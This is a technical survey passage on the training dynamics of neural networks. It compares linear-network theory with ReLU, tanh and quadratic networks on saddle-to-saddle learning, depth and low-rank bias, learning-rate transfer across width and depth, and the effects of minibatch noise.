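They first show that the critical points of a narrow network reappear in every wider one. Suppose a narrow network is at a critical point and one of its units has incoming weights u and outgoing weights v. If two units replace it, both with incoming weights u and with outgoing weights γv and (1 − γ)v, the output stays the same. The gradients of the new weights are equal or proportional to the old ones, which were zero, so the wide network is at a critical point too. If the narrow network could not fit the data, this point is usually a saddle of the wide network. Adding a unit with zero weights often gives a critical point as well.

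The second step explains how training can move between these saddles while the network stays simple. Two units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so they stay equal and act as a single unit. In a ReLU network this extends to units whose weights differ by a positive factor, and in a linear network to any linear dependence between units. Such a set of weights is called an invariant manifold, because gradient flow that starts on it stays on it. A wide network on one of these manifolds computes only what a narrower network could.

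Random initial weights do not lie exactly on a manifold, but Zhang and colleagues identify two mechanisms that bring them close to one. In a two-layer linear network, the weights grow at different rates in different directions. Weights along a mode of strength s start at size ε and grow like e^(st), so when the strongest mode (strength s₁) reaches a size of about 1, the next (strength s₂) has size ε^(1−s₂/s₁). For ε = 0.001 and strengths 3 and 1, that size is 0.01, and the weights are close to rank one. For strengths 3 and 2.9, it is 0.79, and the two modes emerge together.

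When the output is quadratic in a unit's incoming weights, as in simplified attention without the softmax, the separation is between units, and a small initial lead is enough for one unit to grow far larger than the others. The simplest equation of this type is dv/dt = v², with the solution 1/v(t) = 1/v(0) − t. If two units start at 0.0010 and 0.0009, the second is still at 0.009 when the first reaches 1. If growth were proportional to v, the second would have reached 0.9.

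Zhang and colleagues tested the two mechanisms' differing predictions in simulations. Adding heads shortened the attention model's plateaus by bringing the largest starting values closer together, but widening the linear network had little effect. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau after the first from the linear network but not from the attention model. Similar loss curves can therefore have different causes, and changing the width is one way to distinguish them.

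Learning can also proceed in stages without small initial weights. When the simulated linear network started from large low-rank weights plus a small perturbation, the loss first fell exponentially and then went through plateaus and drops. In this theory, the stages depend on the weights starting near a manifold with too few effective units to fit the target.

Tanh networks fit the theory poorly. Near zero they behave like linear networks, so their weights also become nearly rank one. But tanh(2z) is not 2·tanh(z), so the weights of two tanh units do not stay proportional during training. Without that proportionality, nothing leads the network to the saddle with one effective unit, and Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks do not generally move from saddle to saddle. In their simulations, networks with the activation z·tanh(z), which is quadratic near zero, did learn in stages. Whether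 a smooth network learns in stages may therefore depend on the first nonzero term in its activation's Taylor expansion at zero.

### Which unit grows next

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea of units emerging one by one into a procedure that predicts the size and timing of each drop in the loss. It applies to two-layer networks that start from very small weights and whose activation satisfies φ(0) = 0. At each point in training, some units are active and the rest are dormant, with weights too small to affect the output. Training alternates between two steps.

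1. Each dormant unit turns to increase its utility, the average product of its output and the error that the active units leave. It also grows, at a rate proportional to its utility. The direction changes much faster than the size, so the unit is usually well aligned before it matters.
2. When one dormant unit reaches ordinary size, it becomes active. The active units then adjust together until the loss stops falling, which leaves a new error and new utilities for the dormant units.

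For a linear network, the largest utility available in a mode of strength s is s/2, so a unit with weights of total length ‖θ‖ grows at the rate s‖θ‖ and reaches length 1 at t = ln(1/‖θ₀‖)/s. In the worked example, with strengths 3 and 1 and ‖θ₀‖ = √0.002, this gives times of 1.04 and 3.11. The exact solution reaches the same length at 1.07 and 3.45. The procedure ignores the slowdown as a mode approaches its target, but the relative error shrinks as the starting weights get smaller.

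Kunin and colleagues prove that the procedure matches gradient flow in the limit of vanishing starting weights for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights. For ordinary two-layer linear networks, they only conjecture the match. All the units in these networks grow together along the strongest mode, so the procedure has to follow directions in the hidden space instead of separate units. Tanh units should raise the same problem near zero, but they lack the exact symmetry that allows this switch from units to directions in a linear network.

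The main nonlinear test was modular addition, addition that wraps around like hours on a clock. The network's activation squared its input, and cyclic shifts of a fixed pattern represented the numbers. In one experiment with 20 numbers and 18 hidden units, the pattern was a sum of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the strongest wave first and the weakest last, at times close to those the procedure gave. A linear network also learns its modes in order of strength, but the timing differs. The estimated wait for a wave in the modular addition network is proportional to one over the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes the wait eight times as long, compared with twice as long in the linear network.

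That derivation assumes that a group of units with the same frequency activates at once. Kunin and colleagues also note that loss curves in practice do not always show visible steps. They suggest many small steps could add up to a smooth curve, which would make the theory hard to test from the loss alone.

### ReLU networks on perpendicular inputs

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that covers every stage of learning in two-layer ReLU networks whose n training inputs have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Each unit starts with incoming and outgoing weights of equal size α, and the ReLU balance law keeps the two sizes equal. The proof requires at least on the order of log n units, so that every example activates a suitable unit, and far fewer than 2^(n/2).

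As α goes to zero, the network jumps between saddles, and each jump activates one new unit. The unit fits all the remaining examples that activated it at the start and whose labels have the same sign as its outgoing weight. Measure time in units of log(1/α). A dormant unit then has a distance of 1 to cover before it activates, and its speed is

(1/n) × √(sum of y² over the unfitted examples that it can fit)

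Suppose there are four examples, all with label 1. Unit A can fit the first three and unit B the last two, and both have positive outgoing weights. A moves at speed √3/4 and activates at time 2.31. By then B, moving at speed √2/4, has covered 0.82 of the distance it needs to activate. Because A has now fitted the third example, only the fourth still drives B, which slows to speed 1/4 and activates at time 3.04. The data and the random starting weights determine this whole schedule, so it can be computed without training the network.

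Town and colleagues tested the schedule in a simulation with six units and 64 examples, and the loss dropped at the predicted times. To get close to the limit, they started from weights of size e^(−500), about 10^(−217), and had to store the logarithm of the scale separately. The first drop came after roughly 507,000 steps. The simulation doesn't show how distinct the stages would be at starting scales used in practice.

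The linear counterpart of this network has one output and whitened inputs, so it would learn in only one stage. The extra stages come from the activation, and their number depends on which examples each unit responds to at the start. Each new unit typically fits about half of the remaining examples whose labels match its sign, so the number of stages is roughly proportional to log n. In extremely wide networks, some unit responds to all the positive examples and another to all the negative ones. Boursier and colleagues proved in 2022 that such a network needs only two stages. The number of stages therefore depends on the network's width, whereas in a linear network the target determines it.

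### Later stages without a proof

No proof yet describes what happens in deep smooth networks after the first escape. Rawal and DeWeese explain that their argument cannot simply be restarted there, because the layers that began small have grown along one direction and the network is no longer close to the zero function from which the analysis began. Other directions in those layers may still be tiny, and the network could use them later to learn the nonlinear part of the target, perhaps after new plateaus. Rawal and DeWeese's proof also leaves out ReLU, although other work has found that deep ReLU networks escape their first saddle along low-rank directions.

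The framework of Zhang and colleagues has a similar limit. Their results on saddles and invariant manifolds apply to deep networks, but they analyse the motion between saddles only for two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their incoming weights. For deep networks, they run simulations and conjecture that the same distinction predicts which mechanism operates in each layer. Town and colleagues analyse the motion between saddles for ReLU networks with perpendicular inputs, and suggest studying clustered data with perpendicular centres next.

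Physicists have gone further with less rigorous methods. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies a wide two-layer network as it learns to imitate a target network of the same shape. The network has one output, its weights start at ordinary size, and its outgoing weights stay fixed. It first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the target function, while none of its units resembles a particular unit of the target network. Much later, individual units begin to match those of the target network, and the loss drops again. A linear network would learn only the linear part.

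The time before this last drop depends on the lowest degree above two in the activation's Hermite expansion. For tanh that degree is 3, and the number of steps grows as k³/log k for k hidden units. For ReLU it is 4, and the number of steps grows as k⁴/(log k)². Learning the linear and quadratic parts first shortens this time by a constant factor, because it removes some of the gradient's fluctuations. Zhou and colleagues assume rather than prove that the overlaps between units follow a normal distribution before the final stage, and they let the learning rate shrink until SGD noise disappears.

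The case closest to the original linear theory, a tanh network with several outputs and small initial weights, remains open. Such a network should learn the strongest mode first, as a linear network does. It is uncertain whether it then pauses before learning the next one, given the doubts of Zhang and colleagues about tanh. The early tanh simulation by Saxe and colleagues suggests that it can, but it covers only one task.

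## Depth with and without activations

Adding layers to a ReLU network changes how it trains and enlarges the set of functions it can compute. In a linear network only the training changes, because a product of matrices is still a single matrix. Linear theory therefore covers only depth's effect on training, and in a ReLU network the two effects can interact.

### What composition adds

Two ReLU units can compute a tent:

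T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying T to its own output gives two tents side by side, because the inner value goes from 0 to 1 and back. Each further application doubles the number of tents. A network with ten hidden layers of two units each can therefore compute a sawtooth with 512 teeth, or 1,024 straight pieces.

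With a single hidden layer, each unit adds at most one kink, so the same sawtooth takes 1,023 units instead of 20. A shallow network with 100 units can't approximate the sawtooth closely, because its graph has at most 101 straight pieces and crosses the height ½ at most 101 times, while the sawtooth crosses it 1,024 times.

### How depth separates the modes

To see what depth does to training, suppose all L layers of a linear network contribute the same factor v to a mode, so that w = v^L. Gradient flow gives dv/dt = v^(L−1)(s − w), and by the chain rule

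dw/dt = L w^(2−2/L) (s − w)

For L = 1 this is the one-layer equation, and for L = 2 it is the logistic equation. As L grows beyond 2, the power of w rises from 1 toward 2, so small modes grow ever more slowly than large ones. The table uses the worked example again, with strengths 3 and 1 and both modes starting at w₀ = 0.001.

| Layers L | Strong mode half learned at t | Weak mode half learned at t | Weak mode's strength when the strong one is half learned |
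|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 9.14 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 5.22 | 15.53 | 0.002 |

With two layers, the weak mode has grown 14-fold by the time the strong one is half learned, and a smaller initial size would make this factor larger. With three or more layers, a mode grows little for most of the time before it is learned, then grows quickly. When the strong mode begins this quick growth, the weak one has grown only by a factor of about (s₁/(s₁ − s₂))^(L/(L−2)), however small its initial size. For s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, this factor is 3.4 with three layers and 2.25 with four.

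*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely, 2019) derives how small the starting weights must be for modes to emerge one at a time. As two strengths approach each other, the required size shrinks exponentially if L = 2, but only polynomially if L ≥ 3. For example, if the strengths are 1.1 and 1, and the first mode must reach 80% of its target before the second passes 20%, the equation above requires each layer's factor v to start below about 0.0000003 with two layers, 0.07 with three and 0.21 with four. Greater depth therefore allows stepwise learning at much more ordinary starting scales, though the plateaus are longer.

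### Why depth favours low rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its modes with nonzero strength. If several solutions fit the data, a network that learns its modes one at a time can reach a low-rank solution before the later modes have grown, and then stop there.

Suppose the data set three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix to 1 and leave the bottom-right entry free. A one-layer model that starts from zero never changes the free entry, so it learns the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), which has rank two. A deep linear network with small starting weights first follows the stronger mode of the known entries, which has strength 1.62 compared with 0.62 for the other. One mode is enough to fit all three ones, and once they are fitted, no error remains to make the second mode grow. The only rank-one matrix that fits them has a 1 in the free position.

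Weight decay also favours low rank. Building a mode of strength s from L layers takes the smallest sum of squared weights when each layer contributes a factor of s^(1/L), which adds s^(2/L) per layer. With two layers, modes of strength 3 and 1 together add 4 per layer, the same as a single mode of strength 4. With 100 layers, the pair adds 2.02 per layer and the single mode adds 1.03, so the penalty per layer is close to the number of modes.

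*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) proved that something similar happens with ReLU and other activations for which doubling the input doubles the output. As depth grows, the smallest squared weight norm that can represent a function, divided by the depth, converges to a notion of rank for nonlinear functions. A related quantity, the bottleneck rank, is the smallest number of intermediate values through which the function can be computed. The exclusive-or solution |x₁ + x₂| − 1 has bottleneck rank one because it depends on the inputs only through their sum. The paper also shows that too much depth is harmful, because the best solution then has a rank of approximately one even if fitting the data requires a higher rank.

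These results describe the smallest-norm solutions, which gradient flow without weight decay need not find. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2022) gives a counterexample with two hidden units and two inputs of length one, more than 90 but less than 180 degrees apart, whose targets are linearly independent. A rank-one first layer can fit this data if the units point in opposite directions and each is active on one input. But the paper proves that if gradient flow from small weights fits the data, the first layer always ends with rank two. A unit that is active on only one input turns toward that input, so the two units don't end up pointing in opposite directions. A linear network would also need rank two here, so the linear theory holds for this dataset, but a ReLU network can't be relied on to find the lower-rank solution that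 its activation makes possible.

Timor and colleagues proved that in sufficiently deep ReLU networks, the solution with the smallest weights has layers close to rank one on average. They point out that nobody has shown that gradient flow on the squared loss reaches that solution without explicit weight decay.

### The first escape of a deep ReLU network

*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies low rank during training. Its networks have no biases and start from tiny weights. Near zero, the loss is a constant plus a term of degree L in the weights, where L is the network's depth, and the direction of the weights changes much faster than their overall size. The weights therefore settle into an escape direction, along which gradient flow makes them larger without changing their proportions. Escape directions differ in speed, and the fastest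 is called optimal.

In a linear network, every layer has rank one along the optimal direction. For ReLU networks, the paper's main result is that the largest singular value of layer l is at least l^(1/4) times any other. The ReLU also has less effect in later layers, because their input sums become mostly positive.

The theorem is weaker than this summary. The factor l^(1/4) holds only up to a constant, and only for layers beyond c², where c depends on the data and the escape speed. In one of the paper's examples, the data are eight evenly spaced points on a circle with alternating targets of +1 and −1, and a three-layer network escapes at a speed of ½. If deeper networks escape no faster, c is about 38, and the bound is informative only after roughly layer 115,000. The theorem supports a trend with depth but doesn't explain low rank in networks of practical size.

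The same example shows how the two effects of depth can interact. The targets are uncorrelated with the inputs, so a linear network gets no signal from them. In a two-layer ReLU network, the best escape direction uses one unit and has speed 0.414. A third layer lets the network compute ReLU(|x₁| − |x₂|), which matches the targets better and raises the speed to ½, but requires a first layer of rank two. Composing layers can therefore allow a faster escape in a ReLU network if the early layers have higher rank, whereas the optimal speed in a linear network is the strength of the strongest mode at any depth. Gradient descent found the faster direction more often in wider networks.

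Bantzis and colleagues also trained a six-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits. After the network escaped the first saddle, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers 4 to 6, and a second emerged near the end of training. This looks like a linear network learning its modes one at a time. They conjecture that the bottleneck rank, rather than the ordinary rank, increases from one saddle to the next.

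### Linear layers at the end of a ReLU network

Le and Jegelka (2022), in *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon*, proved an exact rank-one result for part of a nonlinear network. They consider a classifier with one output whose last few layers have no activations, while the earlier layers can form almost any ReLU network without biases. If the weights keep growing, as they do under the logistic loss on linearly separable data, each of these final linear layers approaches rank one relative to its norm, and neighbouring layers align.

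The proof uses the balance law, under which the difference between neighbouring linear layers is conserved. As the weights grow, this difference becomes negligible relative to their size, and so do the differences between the layers' singular values. The last matrix is a single row, so it has rank one, and by the balance law the same holds for each linear layer before it, back to the nearest activation. The proof also assumes that the weights eventually stop changing sign.

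Le and Jegelka extend the linear result only to the linear layers of a nonlinear network, because the full balance law fails for general ReLU layers. A standard classifier has only one linear layer, and with a single output, that layer's weight matrix already has rank one before training.

### Weight decay and the point where all weights are zero

As the three-layer example with weights a, b and c showed, weight decay can turn the all-zero point of a linear network into a local minimum. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) proved that this happens for any data when there are three or more layers, and solved for the best weights. Its networks have one output and random noise in the hidden units, as in dropout, which switches off random units during training. At the best solution, every layer after the first has a rank-one weight matrix whose entries all have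 the same magnitude. The only remaining unknown is a root of a polynomial that generally has no closed-form solution.

A chain with one unit per layer shows how the trap at zero changes with depth. If the decay strength is λ and all weights equal v,

dv/dt = v [v^(L−2)(s − v^L) − λ]

When λ < s, small weights grow in a two-layer chain, but in a deeper chain they shrink to zero unless they start above about (λ/s)^(1/(L−2)), where L is the number of layers. For s = 1 and λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.01 with three layers, 0.32 with six and 0.56 with ten. Weights that start at 0.5 therefore grow in the six-layer chain but shrink to zero in the ten-layer chain.

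Ziyin and colleagues also found that the signal needed for any nonzero solution to exist can grow exponentially with depth. That growth comes from the noise in the hidden units. With 100 units per layer and a dropout rate of one half, the required squared signal doubles only about every 70 layers.

These results are applied to nonlinear networks on the grounds that smooth activations are nearly linear around zero. A stronger argument explains the trap itself and also covers ReLU. The outputs of tanh and ReLU are no larger in magnitude than their inputs, so in a network with L layers and no biases, scaling all the weights by a small ε keeps the loss within order ε^L of its value at zero weights. Weight decay adds a term of order ε², which is larger when L ≥ 3. Zero is therefore a local minimum in these networks too, and this part of the linear result transfers exactly.

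In experiments with one hidden layer, Ziyin and colleagues inserted the linear solution into nonlinear networks and varied its scale. The tanh network's loss stayed close to the linear curve, the SiLU network's loss was less close, and the ReLU network's loss matched only for scales on one side of zero. However, one hidden layer is the only depth at which the theory predicts no trap. A more relevant test used ReLU and tanh networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained from standard starting weights. When the signal was weak enough, both networks remained stuck at the trivial solution, while linear regression did not. Under strong weight decay, the performance of a ResNet18 image classifier also fell to that of a trivial model.

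### Carrying a learning rate to a wider network

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, is the best-known rule for reusing a narrow network's learning rate on a wide one. It sets the starting weights and learning rate so that the changes in hidden features neither vanish nor explode as the width grows.

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves that the best learning rate for a linear network under μP converges to a nonzero constant as the width grows. After one step of gradient descent, the network's output is a polynomial in the learning rate η, and under μP the terms above the first degree vanish in this limit. For a single example with target y and an input of typical size, the step on L trained layers then moves the output from about zero to ηLy, which equals y when η = 1/L. With standard starting weights, where the final layer is larger, the best learning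 rate falls to zero as the width grows. Hayou extended the convergence result to any fixed number of steps, provided the limiting loss has a unique best learning rate. ReLU networks with 3, 9 and 27 layers, trained with Adam, also kept nearly the same best learning rate at different widths.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, describe whole training runs, including those with random batches. They replace the individual weights with equations for how features and errors at different times are correlated, in the limit where width and data grow together. The equations reproduce the stable learning rate under μP and its upward drift with width under the scaling that leads to the lazy regime, where feature changes shrink as one over the square root of the width.

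Linear theory correctly predicts the transfer across width that experiments on nonlinear networks had already established. It adds a solvable model in which the cause of this transfer can be identified, and that cause does not involve activations.

### Carrying a learning rate to a deeper network

Depth is harder, and linear theory gives more than one rule for scaling the learning rate with it. In Hayou's formula, the learning rate that minimizes the loss after one step is proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of layers. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, found that one step with learning rate η changes the similarities between features at layer l by an amount proportional to η²(1² + 2² + … + l²), or about η²l³/3. Keeping this change constant as the network deepens requires a learning rate proportional to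 L^(−3/2). When depth increases from 10 to 40 layers, the first rule divides the learning rate by 4 and the second divides it by 8.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, derived the −3/2 exponent for several nonlinear architectures and tested it on image classifiers trained with SGD. At each depth, they looked for the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss after one epoch. Across nine combinations of architecture and dataset, the fitted exponents ranged from −1.18 to −1.57, with a mean of −1.38. With the mean exponent, going from 10 to 40 layers divides the best learning rate by 6.8. Replacing ReLU with GELU changed the exponent only from −1.34 to −1.38, while switching from SGD to Adam weakened it to −1.21. Depth also affects the largest stable learning rate, which may account for part of the shift.

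### Skip connections and normalization

Most modern deep networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In a linear network, each layer then multiplies by I + βW instead of W, where I is the identity matrix and β scales the new branch. With one unit per layer, the whole network computes a(1 + βw₁)(1 + βw₂)…b·x. When all the weights are small, this is approximately abx, however many branches there are. The network leaves zero as a two-layer network does, and moderate weight decay no longer traps it there. The extra layers also stop sharpening the differences between modes near zero. (ResNet18 could still collapse because some of its skip paths contain trained matrices.)

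Each random branch multiplies the variance of the features by about 1 + β². Over ten layers with β = 1, the variance grows by a factor of 1,024. With β = 1/√L, it grows by less than e ≈ 2.7 at any depth. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that β = 1/√L also keeps the best learning rate nearly constant across depths in linear networks, whereas with β = 1 it shifts by several orders of magnitude. The factor β enters twice, once in the gradient and once when the changed weights act on the output, so each layer contributes 1/L and the total does not depend on depth. Scaling the starting weights by 1/√L instead gives the same initial function but not this cancellation. This explains why Wu and colleagues, who scaled the starting weights, still needed smaller learning rates for deeper residual networks.

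Bordelon and Pehlevan tested only linear networks, but earlier experiments on nonlinear networks supported the 1/√L rule. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) reports that, with this rule, learning rates transferred across width and depth in convolutional networks and vision transformers.

Normalization layers rescale features to a fixed mean and variance. When a normalization layer follows a weight matrix, multiplying the matrix by a constant leaves the output unchanged. Small starting weights therefore no longer make the network's output small, and predictions based on a slow start near zero are no longer justified. Normalization also partly replaces the 1/√L factor. If every normalized branch adds a random contribution of the same size, the running total after l branches is proportional to √l, and the next branch changes it by a fraction of about 1/√l. In the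 2023 experiments, learning rates transferred for vision transformers with or without normalization. In residual networks, Wu and colleagues found that batch normalization moved the depth exponent from −1.44 to −1.70, past the predicted value.

The 1/√L rule is less reliable for language models, whose branches contain at least two weight matrices. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) predicted that the rule would probably be brittle there. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) found that the best learning rate for a GPT-2-style transformer changed with depth under rules designed for one matrix per branch. Scaling the branches by 1/L and adjusting the learning rates to match kept the best learning rate stable.

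A linear calculation suggests why. Suppose each branch is βBA, where B and A are matrices. With β = 1/√L, training changes each matrix by about 1/√L, so the product of the two changes, summed over L branches, contributes only L·β·(1/L) = 1/√L to the output. In a very deep network, each branch therefore behaves as if linearized. With β = 1/L and learning rates that let both matrices change by a constant amount, the same sum stays constant. The calculation involves no activations, so a linear network with two matrices per branch should have the same problem. The problem doesn't appear in Bordelon and Pehlevan's model because each branch has only one matrix.

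## What minibatch noise does in a linear network

Most of the linear results so far leave out minibatch noise. Adding it slightly changes when a linear network learns well-separated modes, but not the order in which it learns them. Over longer runs, the noise can also determine which of many equally good solutions the network reaches.

### A differential equation for SGD

Each SGD step moves the weights by −η times the true gradient plus a random error. The error averages zero, and its covariance is Σ(θ)/B, where θ stands for all the weights and Σ(θ) is the covariance of the gradient from one random example. A step therefore adds variance η²Σ/B to the weights. One unit of time contains 1/η steps, so the noise adds variance ηΣ/B per unit of time. For small η, theorists replace the separate steps with a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

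dθ = −(gradient of the loss) dt + √(ηΣ(θ)/B) dZ

where Z is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. As η shrinks the noise term vanishes and gradient flow remains. Doubling the batch size has the same effect on the noise term as halving the learning rate.

Many papers simplify further and give the noise a constant strength, equal in all directions. A network with one hidden unit shows what is wrong with that. Let it compute abx, let x be standard normal, and let the target be y = sx + ε, where ε is label noise with variance σ². Write w = ab. The SGD step is

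a → a + ηgb, b → b + ηga

where g is the batch average of the error times the input. Its mean is s − w. Its variance is (2(s − w)² + σ²)/B, because x² has variance 2.

The same random number g moves both weights, so the noise always points along (b, a). It has no component along (a, −b), the direction in which a grows, b shrinks and the output stays the same. The noise is also proportional to the weights, so it disappears at the saddle a = b = 0. Without label noise, it also disappears once w = s. Constant noise would perturb the weights in every direction at all of these points.

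### Noise along each mode

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, extend this calculation to many modes and L layers. They assume that the SDE describes SGD, that the inputs are whitened and normally distributed, and that every batch is fresh. They also assume that the layers stay balanced and that the network's map stays aligned with the target's modes. Each mode then follows its own one-dimensional equation. The variance of its strength w grows at the rate

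D(w) = (η/B) L² (2(s − w)² + σ²) w^(4(L−1)/L)

which they call the diffusion of the mode. The two-layer case follows from the step above. With balanced weights, a² + b² = 2w, so a step changes w by about 2ηwg, and the variance of that change is 4η²w² times the variance of g.

Corlouer and colleagues emphasize that the diffusion peaks before the network has fully learned a mode, and conclude that SGD noise carries information about the progress of learning. The formula allows a sharper statement. Without noise, a mode grows at the rate f(w) = L w^(2−2/L) (s − w), as the section on depth derived. If there is no label noise, then

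D(w) = (2η/B) f(w)²

so the noise is strongest exactly where learning is fastest. For two layers that is at w = s/2, and for four layers at w = 0.6s. The peak comes before the end of learning for the same reason that an S-shaped curve is steepest before it levels off, and someone who already has the learning curve gains nothing from measuring the noise as well.

This identity fails when there is label noise. In a two-layer network, the peak exists only if σ² is at most s²/4. When σ² = 0.1, the diffusion still peaks for a mode of strength 1, but for a mode of strength 0.4 it keeps rising until the mode is learned.

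### Timing and order

In most of their experiments, Corlouer and colleagues trained networks with 12 inputs, 12 outputs and two or four layers on a target with modes of strength 1, 0.7 and 0.4. They used a batch size of 1, a learning rate of 0.005 and small random starting weights, so neither balance nor alignment held exactly. The measured diffusion still peaked close to where the formula predicted, and its maximum grew in proportion to η and to 1/B. SGD learned the modes from strongest to weakest, as gradient descent does, but took longer. They conclude that noise preserves the stages of learning but changes their speed.

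The one-unit network shows why. Without label noise, g equals (s − w) times the batch average of x². Each SGD step is then exactly a gradient descent step with its learning rate multiplied by a random nonnegative number with mean 1, so the weights follow essentially the same path as in gradient descent, but at an uneven speed.

With several aligned modes, each learns at its own random pace, set by the squared inputs along its direction. By time t, noise has put a mode ahead or behind by about √(2ηt/B). In a two-layer network with a starting strength of 0.001, η = 0.005 and B = 1, modes of strength 3 and 1 reach their halfway points at times 1.33 and 3.45. Noise shifts these times by only about 0.12 and 0.19, too little to change their order. For modes of strength 1.1 and 1, the halfway points are 3.18 and 3.45, and noise typically changes the gap between them by 0.26. By this estimate, the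 weaker mode would come first in about one run in seven. Corlouer and colleagues' finding about order therefore depends on the wide gaps between their modes.

The same analysis shows why minibatch noise delays learning. While w is small, each step multiplies it by (1 + ηsX)², where X is the batch average of x². Random variation in X raises the average of w across runs but lowers the average of its logarithm, which determines how fast w grows in a typical run. This typical growth rate falls by a fraction ηs/B.

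That fraction is only 0.5% for a mode of strength 1 in the paper's setup, but one of the paper's comparisons shows a far larger discrepancy. SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the SDE took about 30. The SDE is supposed to approximate SGD at the same learning rate, so either the approximation failed badly in that run or the two time axes are not comparable. The paper does not explain the gap, which is a reason to distrust the SDE's predictions of timing, but not the predictions about order or the location of the peaks.

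### The drift that noise adds

Noise also shifts the average course of a mode, because w is a product and the errors in its two factors are correlated. Multiplying out one step gives

a′b′ = ab + η(a² + b²)g + η²abg²

The average of g² is (s − w)² + (2(s − w)² + σ²)/B. The first part is there without noise, as an effect of finite steps. The second comes from the noise, and dividing by the duration η of a step turns it into an extra drift:

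(η/B) w (2(s − w)² + σ²)

With several modes, mode i gets a further contribution

(η/B)(sᵢ − wᵢ) Σ wⱼ(sⱼ − wⱼ), summed over all j other than i,

because the same examples disturb the weights from input direction i to output direction j and those from j to i. A term of this sum is zero if mode j is still at zero or already complete. When the stages are well separated, the whole sum is therefore negligible while the network learns mode i. It does push a mode that is still waiting while the network learns another. But that push acts through weights that mix the two modes, and the gradient shrinks those weights again afterwards.

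Corlouer and colleagues give two expressions for this drift, and neither matches the calculation above. For two layers, one is 2(η/B)(s − w) + (η/B)σ, and the other doubles the label-noise term, (η/B)σ. Neither has a factor of w, so both predict a nonzero drift at w = 0. But in the balanced network the paper describes, both weights are zero at that point, so every example has zero gradient and there is no noise to cause a drift. The error does not affect the diffusion formula, which is the part the experiments tested.

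It does affect their conclusion that, with label noise, the final strength of a mode averages slightly more than s. For two layers it should average slightly less. With a = b, each step multiplies a by 1 + ηg, and the logarithm of a can hold steady on average only if the mean of g is about η/2 times the mean of g², or ησ²/(2B). The mean of g is also the mean of s − w, so the mode settles that far below s. At their settings the shift is 0.00025, too small to notice in a histogram whose spread is about 0.02.

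### Fluctuations around a minimum

The spread itself follows from a balance between noise and gradient. For small η, the variance of a fully learned mode is

(ηL/2B) σ² s^(2(L−1)/L)

and it is zero without label noise. In Corlouer and colleagues' simulations, SGD without label noise did end up concentrated at the target strength, and label noise of variance 0.1 spread the final values into a roughly normal distribution. Their simulation of the SDE stayed more spread out than SGD even without label noise. They attribute this to the simulation's time steps, and the spread did shrink when they made the steps finer.

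How far individual weights fluctuate around a minimum depends on the variance of the noise as well as the curvature of the loss. In the one-unit network at its minimum, the curvature along (b, a) is a² + b², and the variance of the noise in that direction is also proportional to a² + b². These factors cancel, so the fluctuations in that direction have variance ησ²/(2B) whatever the curvature. If the noise variance were constant, the fluctuations would be smaller where the curvature was higher.

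Gross, Raulf and Räth (2024), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, study this stage with a fixed dataset. A linear model with more inputs than examples can fit every example exactly, including the label noise. Once it does, each example's gradient is zero and the fluctuations stop. With more examples than inputs, the fluctuations persist. In a two-layer network, they find larger fluctuations in directions where the loss curves more, the opposite of what constant noise would produce. Earlier work had observed this relation. Gross and colleagues attribute it to the coupling between the layers, since it does not appear in their one-layer model.

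### How noise removes imbalance

Under gradient flow, the imbalance a² − b² keeps its starting value forever. For SGD, squaring the two updates and subtracting gives

a′² − b′² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²g²)

The terms of order η cancel. If ηg is not large, the remaining factor is below 1 for either sign of g, so errors in opposite directions do not undo each other.

Without noise, g goes to zero as the network fits the target, and the imbalance stops changing. Label noise keeps g fluctuating. Suppose the inputs are +1 or −1, η = 0.1, σ² = 0.1 and B = 1. After fitting, g² averages about 0.1, so each step removes about a thousandth of the imbalance. The imbalance therefore falls by a factor of e in about 1,000 steps, or slightly fewer because ab also fluctuates around s. For B = 100 it takes about 100,000 steps. Once the imbalance has fallen by this factor, weights that started at (2, 0.5) with s =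 1 have moved to about (1.38, 0.72). This is a long way along the valley of solutions, but the network's output has hardly changed.

*On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) proves a similar result for SGD with finite steps, where the imbalance goes to zero at a rate proportional to the noise variance. This depends on the type of noise, since independent noise of equal strength on a and b would make the weights wander along the valley without limit. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) contrasts the three cases: gradient descent with small steps conserves the imbalance, SGD removes it, and gradient descent with added noise diverges.

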